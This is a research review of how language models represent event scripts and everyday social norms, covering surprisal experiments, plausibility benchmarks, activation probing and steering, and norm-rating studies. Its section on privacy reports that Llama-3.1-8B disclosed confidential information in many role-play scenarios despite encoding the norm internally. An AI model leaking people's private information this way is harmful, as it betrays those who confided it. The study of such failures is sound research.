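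The researchers also ran the models on part of TRIP, a 2021 set of 1,472 story pairs. One story in each pair is plausible and the other contains a physical conflict. *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri, 2026) gives an example from an Italian set modelled on TRIP. George fills a glass with water, puts it in the microwave and turns the microwave on. The water gets hot in the plausible story and cold in the implausible one.

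On TRIP, 14 of the 24 models had reliably higher surprisal at the sentence where the implausible story goes wrong. These models included all seven from the first experiment, two of the blank-filling models, and the original GPT from 2018. The effects were small in the older models. The original GPT had an effect of 0.05, compared with 0.30 for text-davinci-003.

These results make it more credible that the larger models register contradictions, but TRIP is a less controlled test. The later step in the cake story has the same words in every version, whereas in a TRIP pair like George's the measured sentence changes, so part of the difference may come from how common "hot" and "cold" are after "the water got". TRIP also has no stories with an omitted step, so it cannot show whether a model fills one in.

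### Do the models fail to use their script knowledge?

Hong and colleagues conclude from two comparisons that the models do not use script knowledge effectively when they predict upcoming words. The first comparison is weak evidence for this conclusion.

In that comparison, the later step is much more surprising when the text omits its cause than when the text states it. But this should be true of any good predictor. Suppose that half of all party cakes get decorations, and that one in 1,000 stories in which Anne has decorations goes on to mention star-shaped sprinkles. The phrase then has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if she has just fetched decorations, and 1 in 2,000 if the story has not mentioned them. Even a predictor with perfect knowledge of cakes would therefore have one more bit of surprisal in the second case.

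Storytelling habits widen the gap, because an author who mentions the decorations will probably return to them. Surprisal depends on how likely the text is to mention an event next, not on how likely the event is to have happened in the story. A model could encode that people often decorate cakes and still assign a low probability to this author mentioning it. GPT-3's gap in the cake story was more than seven bits, if the logarithms are to base 2, and nobody knows how much of it these habits explain.

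In the other comparison, between omission and negation, a good predictor should resemble the human readers. After the negation, Anne has no sprinkles, so she can hardly add them. If she did so anyway in one story in 50,000, the phrase should have 4.6 bits more surprisal after the negation than after the omission. The models showed no reliable difference in this direction.

But the negated version, unlike the omitted one, mentions the decorations, and Hong and colleagues suggest that this mention kept surprisal low despite the contradiction. Later work makes this plausible. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that models give higher probabilities to words already in the prompt, even random ones. The researchers call this "contextual entrainment". Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same effect for whole sentences, including false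 ones, in 26 models.

A Dutch experiment shows that mentioning an event makes its words more probable even when the text says the event did not happen. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, used 144 short stories. In one, Megan eats either a yellow apple or a yellow pear. The story adds that she did not eat a green apple, or that she did not eat a green pear, and ends by saying that the next morning she "again" ate an apple. This makes sense only if she ate an apple the first time. In ten models, including Qwen3-8B, "apple" was more surprising when she had eaten a pear. But in those incoherent stories, it was less surprising if the text had said that she did *not* eat a green apple than if it had said that she did not eat a green pear.

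In eye-tracking studies, Dutch readers also read a word faster when an earlier denial had mentioned it, so sensitivity to mere mention doesn't prove that a model lacks understanding. The mention offset only part of the incoherence, since "apple" remained more surprising in the incoherent stories than in the coherent ones.

The explanation does not fit Anne's cake perfectly, because Megan's stories repeat the word "apple", while Hong and colleagues kept the two steps free of shared words. For the cake, "decorations" would have to make "sprinkles" more likely by association. GPT-3's figures are weak evidence of this. The probability of "added" fell from 0.02 in the omitted version to 0.01 in the negated one, which should have raised the total surprisal by about one bit. The total barely changed, so "star" must have become slightly more probable after the text said there were no decorations.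 This is a single story with rounded figures, so it proves nothing by itself.

A further version of the story could mention decorations without saying whether Anne had any, which would separate the effect of the mention from the effect of the negation. Liu and Chu offer another method. They traced most of the effect of mention to between 2% and 4% of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, and could turn these off without harming the model's performance. If the gap between the negated and omitted versions widened with those heads off, mere mention had probably narrowed it. The effect also shrinks as models grow, so a larger model might distinguish the two versions without having any heads turned off.

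### How much the statistics can carry

Each model had only one surprisal value per story and version, 63 at most. With so few values, the lack of a reliable difference between omission and negation is not evidence that the two were equal. For text-davinci-003, the data are consistent with surprisal being anywhere from about 12% lower to about a third higher after the negation than after the omission.

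Hong and colleagues also did not correct for the number of tests. With 24 models and a 5% threshold, about one would appear to register the contradiction by chance. The researchers acknowledge that a stricter analysis would leave only text-davinci-003 with a reliable effect in the story set. The TRIP results partly make up for this, since the gap between omitted and stated steps is significant at the 0.1% level in six of the seven models. However, a good predictor should show that gap anyway.

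The human and model measures don't cover the same words either. Surprisal covers only the later step, about five words on average. The reading times cover the whole paragraph containing that step, about 13 words, including what the character does next. Some of the human slowdown may have come after the sprinkles, as readers tried to make sense of what they had just read. The surprisal measure would miss any such delay.

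### What surprisal can reveal about a script

More stories would not settle whether surprisal is the right measure, though there are good reasons to use it. *Strong Prediction* examines the N400, an electrical brain signal that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is usually larger for unexpected words. GPT-3's surprisal explained the size of this signal better than people's own guesses about the next word did.

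Surprisal is a weaker predictor of how readers recover from a violation. *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects* (2026) cites several studies in which it underestimated how much people slow down when a sentence breaks their grammatical expectations. Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) examined scripts more directly, comparing surprisal from language models with the N400 and with the P600, a later response that often follows words that are hard to fit into the meaning of the text. Surprisal accounted for the P600 when a word was of the wrong kind for its verb, but not for subtler violations of script knowledge. For some implausible words that are associated with their context, it also predicted a larger N400 that people did not show. A mismatch between surprisal and human reactions can therefore come from the measure as well as from a gap in the model's knowledge.

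Comparisons between models have a similar weakness. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) studied how three small models arrive at their predictions. The models' probabilities correlated with people's guesses to a similar degree, but the models reached them through quite different changes from layer to layer. They therefore warn against treating surprisal from different models as interchangeable. They also found that models and people agreed least about improbable words. This is a problem for the cake story, where almost all of the surprisal comes from the word "star". A baking script includes decorating the cake but doesn't specify the shape of the sprinkles, and GPT-3 gave "star" a probability of at most around 1 in 100,000.

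The models' next-word probabilities in this experiment did not distinguish a skipped step from a cancelled one, whereas human reading times did. This does not show that the models lacked the script. GPT-2 had already turned out to have more script knowledge than its answers to prompts revealed, and surprisal could also miss some of what these models know.

### Tests on later models

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of stated, negated and omitted steps on models released in 2025 or 2026. This would be feasible with open-weight models, which Takmaz and colleagues used to obtain their surprisal values. Their study is the closest successor, but its example of Megan's fruit involves no routine and no omitted step. Other recent tests include a direct question about whether something is wrong, so they measure the model's judgment after a hint.

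Bengoetxea and colleagues posed three increasingly difficult questions about 356 Italian stories like George's. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, correctly classified 88% of the stories as plausible or implausible. Because two thirds of them were implausible, always answering "implausible" would have scored 67%. Llama identified the clashing sentences in 65% of the implausible stories, but it also named the physical property involved, such as temperature, in only 36%. So the model could often tell that a story was wrong without being able to say why.

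Longer stories are harder for models. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, took fairy tales and other short stories and rewrote the later parts to contradict a fact from the beginning. They tested models on 414 stories, half with such an error, averaging 731 words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 76% of the stories correctly, the same as a group of nine English students who read a sample of them. OpenAI's o1 reached about 70% and GPT-4o 64%. In a second set, averaging 2,700 words, the best score was o1's 61%, and most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

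The students' mistakes were mostly overlooked details, while the models more often flagged inconsistencies that weren't there, such as a character's bluff or a fairy tale's magic. A model that cannot tell a bluff from a plot error may also have trouble telling a rude remark from a joke.

Sclar and colleagues also had models summarise fairy tales, and found that the summaries often left out an event that a later one needed. In one tale, a dragon is in the middle of a year-long sleep when his brothers wake him, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary omitted the brothers, so the dragon goes straight from sleeping to chasing. An author can leave out Anne's search for cake decorations because readers will fill it in from the script, but they have no script to explain how a dragon just described as asleep came to be chasing the prince.

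## Plausible and implausible events in a model's probabilities and internal states

A model can describe an event correctly because it has memorised a similar sentence, and it can answer a direct question wrongly even when it knows the answer. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, asked MPT-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, to rate from 1 to 5 how much sense short scenarios made. It rated the sensible versions above the nonsensical ones only 2% of the time, largely because it tended to give every scenario the same rating. But when the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the sentences, it was right 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

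Correct answers are therefore an unreliable sign of event knowledge. A better sign is that a model assigns higher probabilities to plausible events than to implausible ones, however they are worded. Another is that its activations differ between plausible and implausible events, and that this difference also holds for new kinds of event.

### Laptops, nannies and actors

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Event Knowledge in Large Language Models*, compared the probabilities that five models gave to plausible and implausible sentences. Each sentence describes a single action, so it is closer to one step of a script than to a whole script. The pairs were of four kinds:

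- *Impossible events* (128 pairs). "The teacher bought the laptop" becomes "The laptop bought the teacher".
- *Unlikely events* (129 pairs). "The nanny tutored the boy" becomes "The boy tutored the nanny".
- *Unusual objects* (395 pairs). An actor wins a battle instead of an award.
- *Clear role swaps* (38 pairs). A criminal arrests a cop.

The models date from 2018 to 2023 and were trained only to predict words, not to follow instructions. A model got a pair right if it gave the plausible sentence the higher probability. People rated the sentences from 1 to 7, and their answer counted as right if the plausible sentence had the higher average rating. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model and the human raters got right.

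| | Impossible events | Unlikely events | Unusual objects | Clear role swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 95 | 99 | 100 |
| MPT (30 billion parameters) | 97 | 84 | 93 | 89 |
| GPT-J | 93 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| GPT-2 | 95 | 74 | 88 | 84 |
| RoBERTa | 98 | 78 | 91 | 79 |
| BERT | 95 | 77 | 86 | 89 |

The models were nearly as good as people at rejecting impossible events, such as a laptop buying a teacher, but they chose wrongly in 16% to 26% of the unlikely-event pairs. People scored perfectly on impossible events partly because the researchers kept only raters who scored the plausible sentences in that group at least one point higher than the impossible ones.

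The unlikely events were also harder for people and used rarer words, which might explain the models' errors. This explanation is less convincing because every model also scored below people on the unusual objects and clear role swaps, which used more common words and which people found very easy. However, there were only 38 role swaps, and the gap on them was not statistically significant for MPT and BERT.

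Kauf and colleagues suggest that models learn the two contrasts differently. A verb such as "buy" needs a living buyer, and writers break this rule so rarely that a model can learn it from word patterns. But writers often describe unlikely events, because they prefer to report remarkable things. A boy tutoring his nanny makes a better story than the reverse, so a model may learn to expect it too often. Larger models did better on unlikely events, so today's models probably make fewer of these errors.

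The laptop that buys a teacher may also be inconceivable rather than impossible. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) class it that way in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, which distinguishes four kinds of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with "yesterday" inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense in any world. The high scores may thus show only that models avoid nonsense. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether models prefer possible sentences to impossible ones. When the impossible ending suited the topic, as when a brake gives a car a parking ticket, every model preferred the impossible sentence at least half the time.

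### Unlikely is not the same as wrong

Most norm violations are possible events, like the boy and nanny example, rather than nonsense, like the laptop example. A guest can easily leave without paying, so a model that rejects only nonsense would miss the violation.

Some of the pairs that most models got wrong depend on social roles. Only two of the five models assigned a higher probability to a principal scolding a child than to a child scolding a principal. People's ratings of the two sentences differed by 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only one model assigned a higher probability to a craftsman teaching a trainee than to a trainee teaching a craftsman.

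Even perfect scores on such pairs would not show that a model notices norm violations. Some implausible events, such as the boy tutoring his nanny, wrong nobody, and some violations, such as diners being rude to waiters, happen every day. Kauf and colleagues also included 134 control pairs that are plausible either way round, such as a cheerleader kissing a quarterback and the reverse. Models and people gave the two versions similar scores, as expected. But either kiss would be wrong if the other person had refused it, and this cannot be judged from plausibility.

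The paired format also makes the task easier than noticing an implausible event in a story. A reader who comes across a child scolding a principal has no second version to compare it with, and a sentence's probability alone is a poor guide to whether the event is plausible. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's ratings of the plausible and implausible versions of the unlikely events differed by 0.38 on average, while the models' scores differed by only 0.06.

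The models' scores depended heavily on word choice. The researchers compared pairs of sentences that meant nearly the same thing, such as one about a teacher buying a laptop and "The instructor purchased the computer." People's ratings of the two wordings correlated at 0.90, while the models' scores correlated at between 0.27 and 0.56.

### Polite and rude behaviour in EWoK

EWoK, the test from which the MPT-7B example comes, avoids some of this problem by comparing each sentence with itself in two contexts. It has 4,374 items in 11 areas of knowledge. With names filled in, one of its social items reads:

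- *Contexts.* "Ali is being polite towards Chao" or "Ali is being rude towards Chao".
- *Targets.* "Ali is respecting Chao" or "Ali is insulting Chao".

The model earns half a point for each of these conditions that its probabilities satisfy:

P(respecting | polite) > P(respecting | rude)

P(insulting | rude) > P(insulting | polite)

If "insulting" is a rare word, it is equally rare in both contexts, so its rarity cannot decide the result. Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and collected ratings from people. The table gives the percentage scores for the social and physical areas.

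| Area | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | 85.9 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Social properties | 83.9 | 90.5 | 99.7 |
| Social relations | 76.1 | 85.6 | 99.2 |
| Physical dynamics | 70.6 | 92.0 | 83.3 |
| Physical interactions | 67.2 | 75.9 | 91.0 |
| Physical relations | 62.7 | 72.3 | 88.6 |

Social interactions were the easiest of the 11 areas for the models, and physical relations were among the hardest. This doesn't mean that the models understood manners better than objects, because the context in the example already calls Ali rude, and a model needs only to associate "rude" with "insulting". It would have to know more about manners if the context said instead that Ali kept his headphones on while Chao was speaking.

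The researchers found that the area still affected scores after they accounted for item design, sentence length and word frequency. They did not account for how strongly the words in an item are associated, although a simple program based on word associations partly predicted which items the models would get right. Social relations, where the models did worse, include items that are harder to solve by association. In one, both names appear in every version, and the model must infer which person is the boss from who pays whom a salary.

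### Plausibility in the activations

A model's activations might separate plausible from implausible events more cleanly than its probabilities do.

Kauf and colleagues trained a probe on each layer of their models. In the late layers, probes for impossible events matched the ceiling set by probes trained on human ratings. Probes for unlikely events beat chance but mostly stayed below that ceiling. Probes trained on impossible events did much worse when tested on unlikely ones, so they had probably learned something narrower than plausibility, such as whether the verb had a living subject.

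Some probes also depended on word order. Probes trained on active sentences and tested on passive ones, or the reverse, scored below chance in the early layers. Probes trained on a mixture worked on both.

Lepori and colleagues used a simpler method on newer models. They took pairs of sentences from different categories, such as a probable and an impossible event, and subtracted the less probable sentence's activations at the final full stop from the more probable sentence's. They averaged these differences to get a direction in activation space. In a new pair, they took the sentence whose activations lay further along that direction to describe the more probable event.

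In models with at least two billion parameters, this method classified events from other datasets at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much better. For example, 5% of people thought someone could be about to clean a cloud. The estimate based on the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B was 9%, while the one based on its sentence probabilities was 57%. The weakness that Kauf and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to using probability as the measure.

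With increasing model size and training, inconceivable events separated from the rest first, and improbable events separated from impossible ones last. None of the directions that separate these categories marks an event as improper.

### Social changes in stories a model has yet to write

A reader who knows the script for a restaurant meal can expect the bill before it arrives. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, looked for a broader kind of expectation in four open-weight models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote 500 stories in response to a request for a long story. Another model, GPT-6 Sol, marked the main events and labelled each as a change within a character, a social change, a change in the story's world, or some combination. A social change, such as a new alliance, a conflict or a rise in status, did not have to break a norm.

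At the end of each event, probes predicted the labels of later events. They were scored by average precision, which is higher when a probe ranks events with the right label above the others. The baseline is a predictor that always gives the same answer, and its score equals the proportion of events with that label. For social changes in the next event, the probes scored 0.68 in OLMo (baseline 0.37), 0.67 in Gemma (0.28), 0.40 in Qwen (0.19) and 0.40 in Mistral (0.25).

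With the three labels combined, the probes beat this baseline for at least four events ahead in every model. This does not mean that the models had planned four events ahead, since anyone who reads about a feud can guess that a fight or a reconciliation may follow. Jung and colleagues therefore trained other predictors on numerical summaries of the story so far, without access to the models' activations. Predictions from the activations were reliably better than these only for the next event, and for social changes in Qwen, even that advantage could have been due to chance.

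The researchers then tried *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's activations while it writes. They used the direction their probe had learned for social changes. Without steering, 39% of the events in an average OLMo story were social. At one fairly high strength, adding the direction raised this to 57% and subtracting it lowered it to 15%. Adding a random direction of the same size gave 33%, so merely disturbing the model does not explain the rise or most of the fall.

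The same method failed in Gemma, even though the probes had detected upcoming social changes there about as well as in OLMo. At higher strengths, both adding and subtracting the direction reduced social events, and the stories became incoherent. Steering showed that the direction can influence OLMo's stories, which decoding could not show. It did not show that OLMo relies on the direction without intervention. The steering also changed how often the other kinds of event occurred, so it did not control social changes precisely.

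### From a successful probe to evidence of use

Even if a probe could detect with 90% accuracy whether the guest in a restaurant story has paid, researchers would have to rule out several other explanations before concluding that the model uses this information to judge the guest.

1. *The pattern may be accidental.* A layer can have thousands of activations, so a probe can find some pattern that fits almost any small set of labels. Researchers can test it on new stories and train another probe on shuffled labels. If the second probe also succeeds, the first result means little.
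2. *The probe may depend on wording.* Perhaps "without" appears mainly in stories where the guest has not paid. A classifier that receives only the text shows how far wording alone can go. Testing the probe on taxi rides after training it on restaurants also makes such shortcuts less useful.
3. *The probe may have learned something that accompanies non-payment.* Stories about unpaid bills may contain more angry waiters. Minimal pairs help here because they keep the waiter's mood the same.
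4. *The model may not use the information.* It may be a by-product of predicting words, or disappear before the model answers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that could tell true statements from false ones in the early to middle layers. In later layers, the information was gone or no longer in a form that a simple probe could detect. To test for use, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the judgement changes.
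5. *The change may work for the wrong reason.* A strong push can upset the whole computation. Researchers should compare it with a random push of the same size and check that unrelated answers stay the same.

Activation patching is a more precise intervention that copies activations from one story into another at a chosen point. Researchers could copy a few activations from the story in which the guest leaves because of a fire alarm into the one in which the guest leaves because of a phone call. If the model then excuses the guest with the phone, those activations affect its judgement. If its judgement stays the same, the researchers may have chosen the wrong place, so a failed intervention does not prove that the model never uses the information.

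### Obligation and privacy

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) applies many of these checks to judgements of responsibility and blame. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose the target of an artillery exercise. The platoon leader orders a strike on a building despite knowing that workers are inside, which the general does not know. The models had to judge how responsible each person was and how much blame each deserved.

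The researchers probed five small models, with one to eight billion parameters, for factors that affect how people assign blame. These included whether a person acted intentionally and whether they had an obligation to prevent the harm. For both factors, the probes approached 90% accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen models, compared with 50% for chance. Probes with shuffled labels stayed near chance. At most layers of these three models, the probes also beat a classifier that used only the words of the story.

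Yu and colleagues then pushed the activations along the directions the probes had learned. A direction passed their test if pushing along it moved the judgement the expected way on reliably more than half of the questions, compared with each of three baselines: no push, a random push, and a push derived from shuffled labels. The directions for intention and obligation passed in all five models at 60% and 80% of the way through the layers.

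Across all five factors, 33 of the 50 combinations of factor, model and type of judgement passed at 60% depth, but only nine did at the final layer. The probes still worked well in the late layers, so a probe can easily detect information in layers where changing it has little effect.

This is good evidence that obligation affects how these models judge blame, at least when asked directly. However, the models reasoned step by step before answering, and the main probes used activations from the moment of the answer, so the probes may have detected an obligation that the model had just put into words.

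Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, came closer to probing a social norm by studying when it is acceptable to pass on personal information. This depends on what the information is, who receives it and on what terms. For example, Steve may confide in his friend Nancy, but Nancy should not tell Bob. They probed four models with seven or eight billion parameters, and report that the probes separated acceptable from unacceptable disclosures almost perfectly in their own template-based examples. On an existing set of scenarios, a probe trained on those examples ranked an acceptable disclosure above an unacceptable one up to 84% of the time.

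Yet Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four models, revealed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios. Sharing was appropriate in half of the scenarios, so if all the leaks occurred in the other half, the model leaked in 85% of the scenarios where it should have withheld the information. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the norm but failed to act on it.

The difference may also come from the prompts. For the probes, the researchers put each scenario in a template that called for a judgement, while in the role-plays the model only had to respond in character. The model may therefore be better at judging a disclosure when asked than at noticing the problem unprompted.

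Changing the model's activations can evidently affect what it reveals. Steering along three directions together (for the type of information, the recipient and the terms) reduced leaks from 42.5% to 5%, but steering along any one of them alone increased leaks.

No published study appears to have isolated a script such as the restaurant meal, or a violation of one, in a model's activations. Researchers could start with the two guests who leave without paying. They could train a probe on many such pairs of restaurant stories, test it on stories about taxi rides and haircuts, and compare it with a classifier that uses only the text. To test whether the model notices violations unprompted, they would ask it only to summarise each story, with no question about conduct. They could then patch activations between the two versions and check whether this changes whether the summary describes the unpaid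 bill as a wrong.

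## Rating how appropriate a behaviour is in a situation

The most direct way to test whether a model knows a norm is to ask it how appropriate an action is in a given situation. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked four models hundreds of such questions. The models' answers were closer to average American opinion than those of nearly all the Americans in the study.

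The method goes back to 1974, when Price and Bouffard had people rate everyday behaviours in different situations. Strimling and colleagues combined each of 37 behaviours, such as belching, reading and taking a selfie, with each of 15 situations, such as a bus, a church, a job interview and one's own room. This made 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 of these scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

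### Closer to the average than the people themselves

The models had a slightly different task. The researchers asked them to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated a scenario, and to estimate the average rating to two decimals without any explanation. They specified in the prompt that "writing on a bus" meant writing while riding the bus, not on its surface. They asked about each scenario five times and averaged the answers.

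They scored people and models by mean absolute error, the average distance between a rater's answers and the group's averages:

mean absolute error = average of |rating − average human rating|

If people rate a scenario 6.4 on average, a model's estimate of 5 is off by 1.4, and so is an estimate of 7.8. People could only answer in whole numbers, so the researchers also scored the models' estimates after rounding them to whole numbers.

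| Model | Mean absolute error | People with a larger error | The same, after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4.5's ratings were closer to the average human ratings than any participant's were. They explained 89% of the variation in the human averages (an R² of 0.89). GPT-5 explained 91% but had a larger mean error. This is possible because R² here depends on the relative positions of the scenarios, so it can be high even if a model's ratings are all somewhat too high or too spread out. Claude Sonnet 4 explained 82%, and it often repeated certain ratings, such as 2.35, 4.25 and 7.85.

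### Were people and models doing the same thing?

The models predicted the average rating, while people gave their own, which puts people at a disadvantage in the comparison. If half of them rate a kiss at the movies 2 and the other half rate it 8, the average is 5. A model that answers 5 has no error, while every person is off by 3, even those who know exactly how opinion divides.

Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness report what their society accepts more than what they personally prefer. If so, each participant was also estimating a shared standard. This is convincing for settled matters such as shouting in church, which even people who enjoy shouting would rate low. But a dog owner and someone with an allergy may each rate bringing a dog to a bar by their own preferences, so the argument is less convincing there.

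The same four researchers later collected estimates from 320 people for *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026) and compared them with those of six models on the same 555 scenarios. The models still clearly beat the average person, though that is a more modest claim than beating 96% of people. People often gave extreme ratings even when they were supposed to estimate an average, so personal opinion cannot have been the only source of their errors.

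People did have one advantage in that their mistakes differed from person to person and largely cancelled out when the researchers averaged their ratings. The models tended to share the same mistakes, so averaging several models helped little. The best estimates came from combining people's ratings with the models' ratings.

### Why a good rating is not noticing

These results are strong evidence that models can judge everyday behaviour when asked, but not that they notice a breach unprompted. When asked about eating at a job interview, for example, a model doesn't have to pick out the eating from everything else that happened. Later experiments with group chats omit such questions.

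A rating also doesn't show where a violation begins. Participants gave reading on a downtown sidewalk an average of 4.45, kissing at the movies 4.57 and running in one's own room 5.15. Kissing at the movies might annoy people sitting nearby, but running alone in one's room wrongs nobody. The scale evidently mixes what is odd with what is wrong. A program that flagged every behaviour rated below 5 would flag reading on a sidewalk, which most people wouldn't consider a violation.

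A rating also doesn't predict who would object and how, which *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang et al., 2026) treats as a separate kind of social knowledge. And a model that knows a norm may still break it. The model that revealed secrets in role-plays, although its activations distinguished proper from improper disclosures, may be an example. In *LLM knowledge of social norms*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) praises the study but objects to a blog post by three of its authors that, in his view, conflated knowing norms with being inclined to follow them.

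### Reading in church and waving at home

GPT-4.5's two largest errors were about harmless acts. It rated reading in church 2.73, compared with 6.43 from people, and waving to a friend in one's own room 3.02, compared with 7.72. The table compares the four models on six of the ten scenarios that GPT-4.5 got most wrong, including these two.

| Scenario | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
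|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 | 8.85 | 7.85 | 8.42 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Drink water at a job interview | 5.39 | 7.85 | 8.28 | 6.85 | 7.35 |

The models share some of these errors. All four rated mumbling at the movies too low and kissing there too high. But only GPT-4.5 rated the wave as inappropriate, and GPT-5 rated reading in church higher than people did. Over all 555 scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60. A little of this correlation comes from error in the human averages, which have a typical standard error of 0.32. If one average is too high, every model will appear to have rated that scenario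 too low. By a rough calculation, this would produce a correlation of only about 0.1, so most of the correlation reflects errors the models share.

Strimling and colleagues think the models rated reading in church as a solitary activity that might disturb the service, whereas people thought of the congregation reading hymns, prayers and scripture. If so, the models' ratings did not reflect the script for a church service. This would also explain why Claude Sonnet 4 rated reading in class about as low as reading in church, even though reading is a large part of what a class is for.

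The wording could explain as much. "Read in church" does not say what the person is reading or when. It could mean following a psalm in the prayer book as part of the service, or reading a thriller during the sermon. A model may know that the first is appropriate and the second is not, but have rated the second. "Wave to a friend in one's own room" is even odder because it does not say where the friend is. Waving makes sense if the friend is on a video call or passing the window, but is peculiar if they are sitting on the same bed. GPT-4.5 may have given the scene a low rating because it is odd, not because it is rude. Nobody can check how the model read either phrase because the prompt forbade explanations.

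Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking people and models to rate a minimal pair, such as "reading the psalm aloud with the congregation" and "reading a novel during the sermon". If a model's ratings then matched people's on both, the model already had the relevant knowledge and had only interpreted the short phrase differently. If it still gave the psalm a low rating, it would lack some knowledge of church services.

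The explanation for mumbling is less persuasive. Strimling and colleagues point out that mumbling is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema, and suggest that the models missed this because the word usually has negative connotations. But people rated it only 4.00, below the middle of the scale, so they didn't favour it either. For kissing, the researchers suspect that the models' ratings reflect films and novels, which portray it more favourably than people in nearby seats would describe it.

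They also suggest that systems that learn only from patterns in text may be unable to gain some kinds of social understanding. The table gives little support for this. GPT-5 was almost exactly right about reading in class, where the other three failed, so at least that error is not inherent to language models.

### NormBank and the missing details

An earlier project, *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), tried to record such details. It contains 155,000 norms, each tied to a setting and usually to further conditions. Its scheme draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to the theatre and on Schank and Abelson's scripts. An entry can specify the setting (a restaurant), the surroundings (uncrowded, at night), people's roles (customer, server), their attributes (such as age) and what else they are doing.

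Most datasets of this kind start with a situation and record what people should do in it. Ziems and colleagues instead gave annotators a behaviour in a setting and asked when it would be expected, okay or unexpected. Spitting at the dentist's, for example, is unexpected from the dentist or from a patient who is still checking in. Drinking coffee in a café is normal for a customer but not for a barista on duty.

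Such conditions have to be judged together, not one at a time. It is usually okay to drink soda while working, and okay for a waiter to drink soda, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic, because a new fact can overturn a conclusion that was sound without it. A fire alarm, for example, excuses the guest who leaves without paying. An earlier program called Delphi, which rated actions without such conditions, rated yelling and clenching one's fists as inappropriate. Ziems and colleagues give the counterexample of people on a roller coaster, who do both.

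NormBank has weaknesses as an answer key. Its "expected" label covers both what duty requires and what is merely very likely, so the labels don't clearly separate what people ought to do from what they actually do. When other people checked a sample, the majority considered only about half of the entries fully correct. Some of the disagreement came from gaps in annotators' knowledge. One annotator marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, while another, who apparently did not know the custom, marked it as unexpected. The annotators all lived in the United States, as did the participants in the survey of 555 scenarios.

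### Ninety societies that look too much alike

Whether a behaviour violates a norm can depend on the country as much as on the situation. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tests how well models know these differences. In a survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours were in each of 10 situations, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then estimated each society's average rating for each of the 150 scenarios.

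Within a single society, the models' estimates still correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87 on average, so they could generally tell acceptable behaviour from unacceptable. They were much worse at predicting how societies differed. The differences they predicted were less than half as large as the real ones. For a given scenario, their estimates correlated with the survey across societies at only 0.23 to 0.33 on average, so they often misjudged which societies were stricter.

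A model whose ratings are close to the worldwide average would miss violations where people are much stricter than elsewhere about some behaviour, and raise false alarms where they are much more relaxed.

The models' advantage over individuals also shrank. On average across the 90 societies, they came closer to the local average than 46% to 82% of respondents, depending on the model. GPT-5 came closer than 94% of respondents in its best society and 5% in its worst. These figures are not directly comparable with the American ones because the scenarios and the scale were different. The models did worse partly because they all rated behaviour as less acceptable overall than people did.

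The models knew how societies differed better for some behaviours than for others. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey across societies at 0.62 for kissing on the mouth and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The survey had also asked why someone who disapproved of a behaviour would object to it, for instance because it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. The models knew the differences between societies best when people named vulgarity as the objection. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about these differences than about others.

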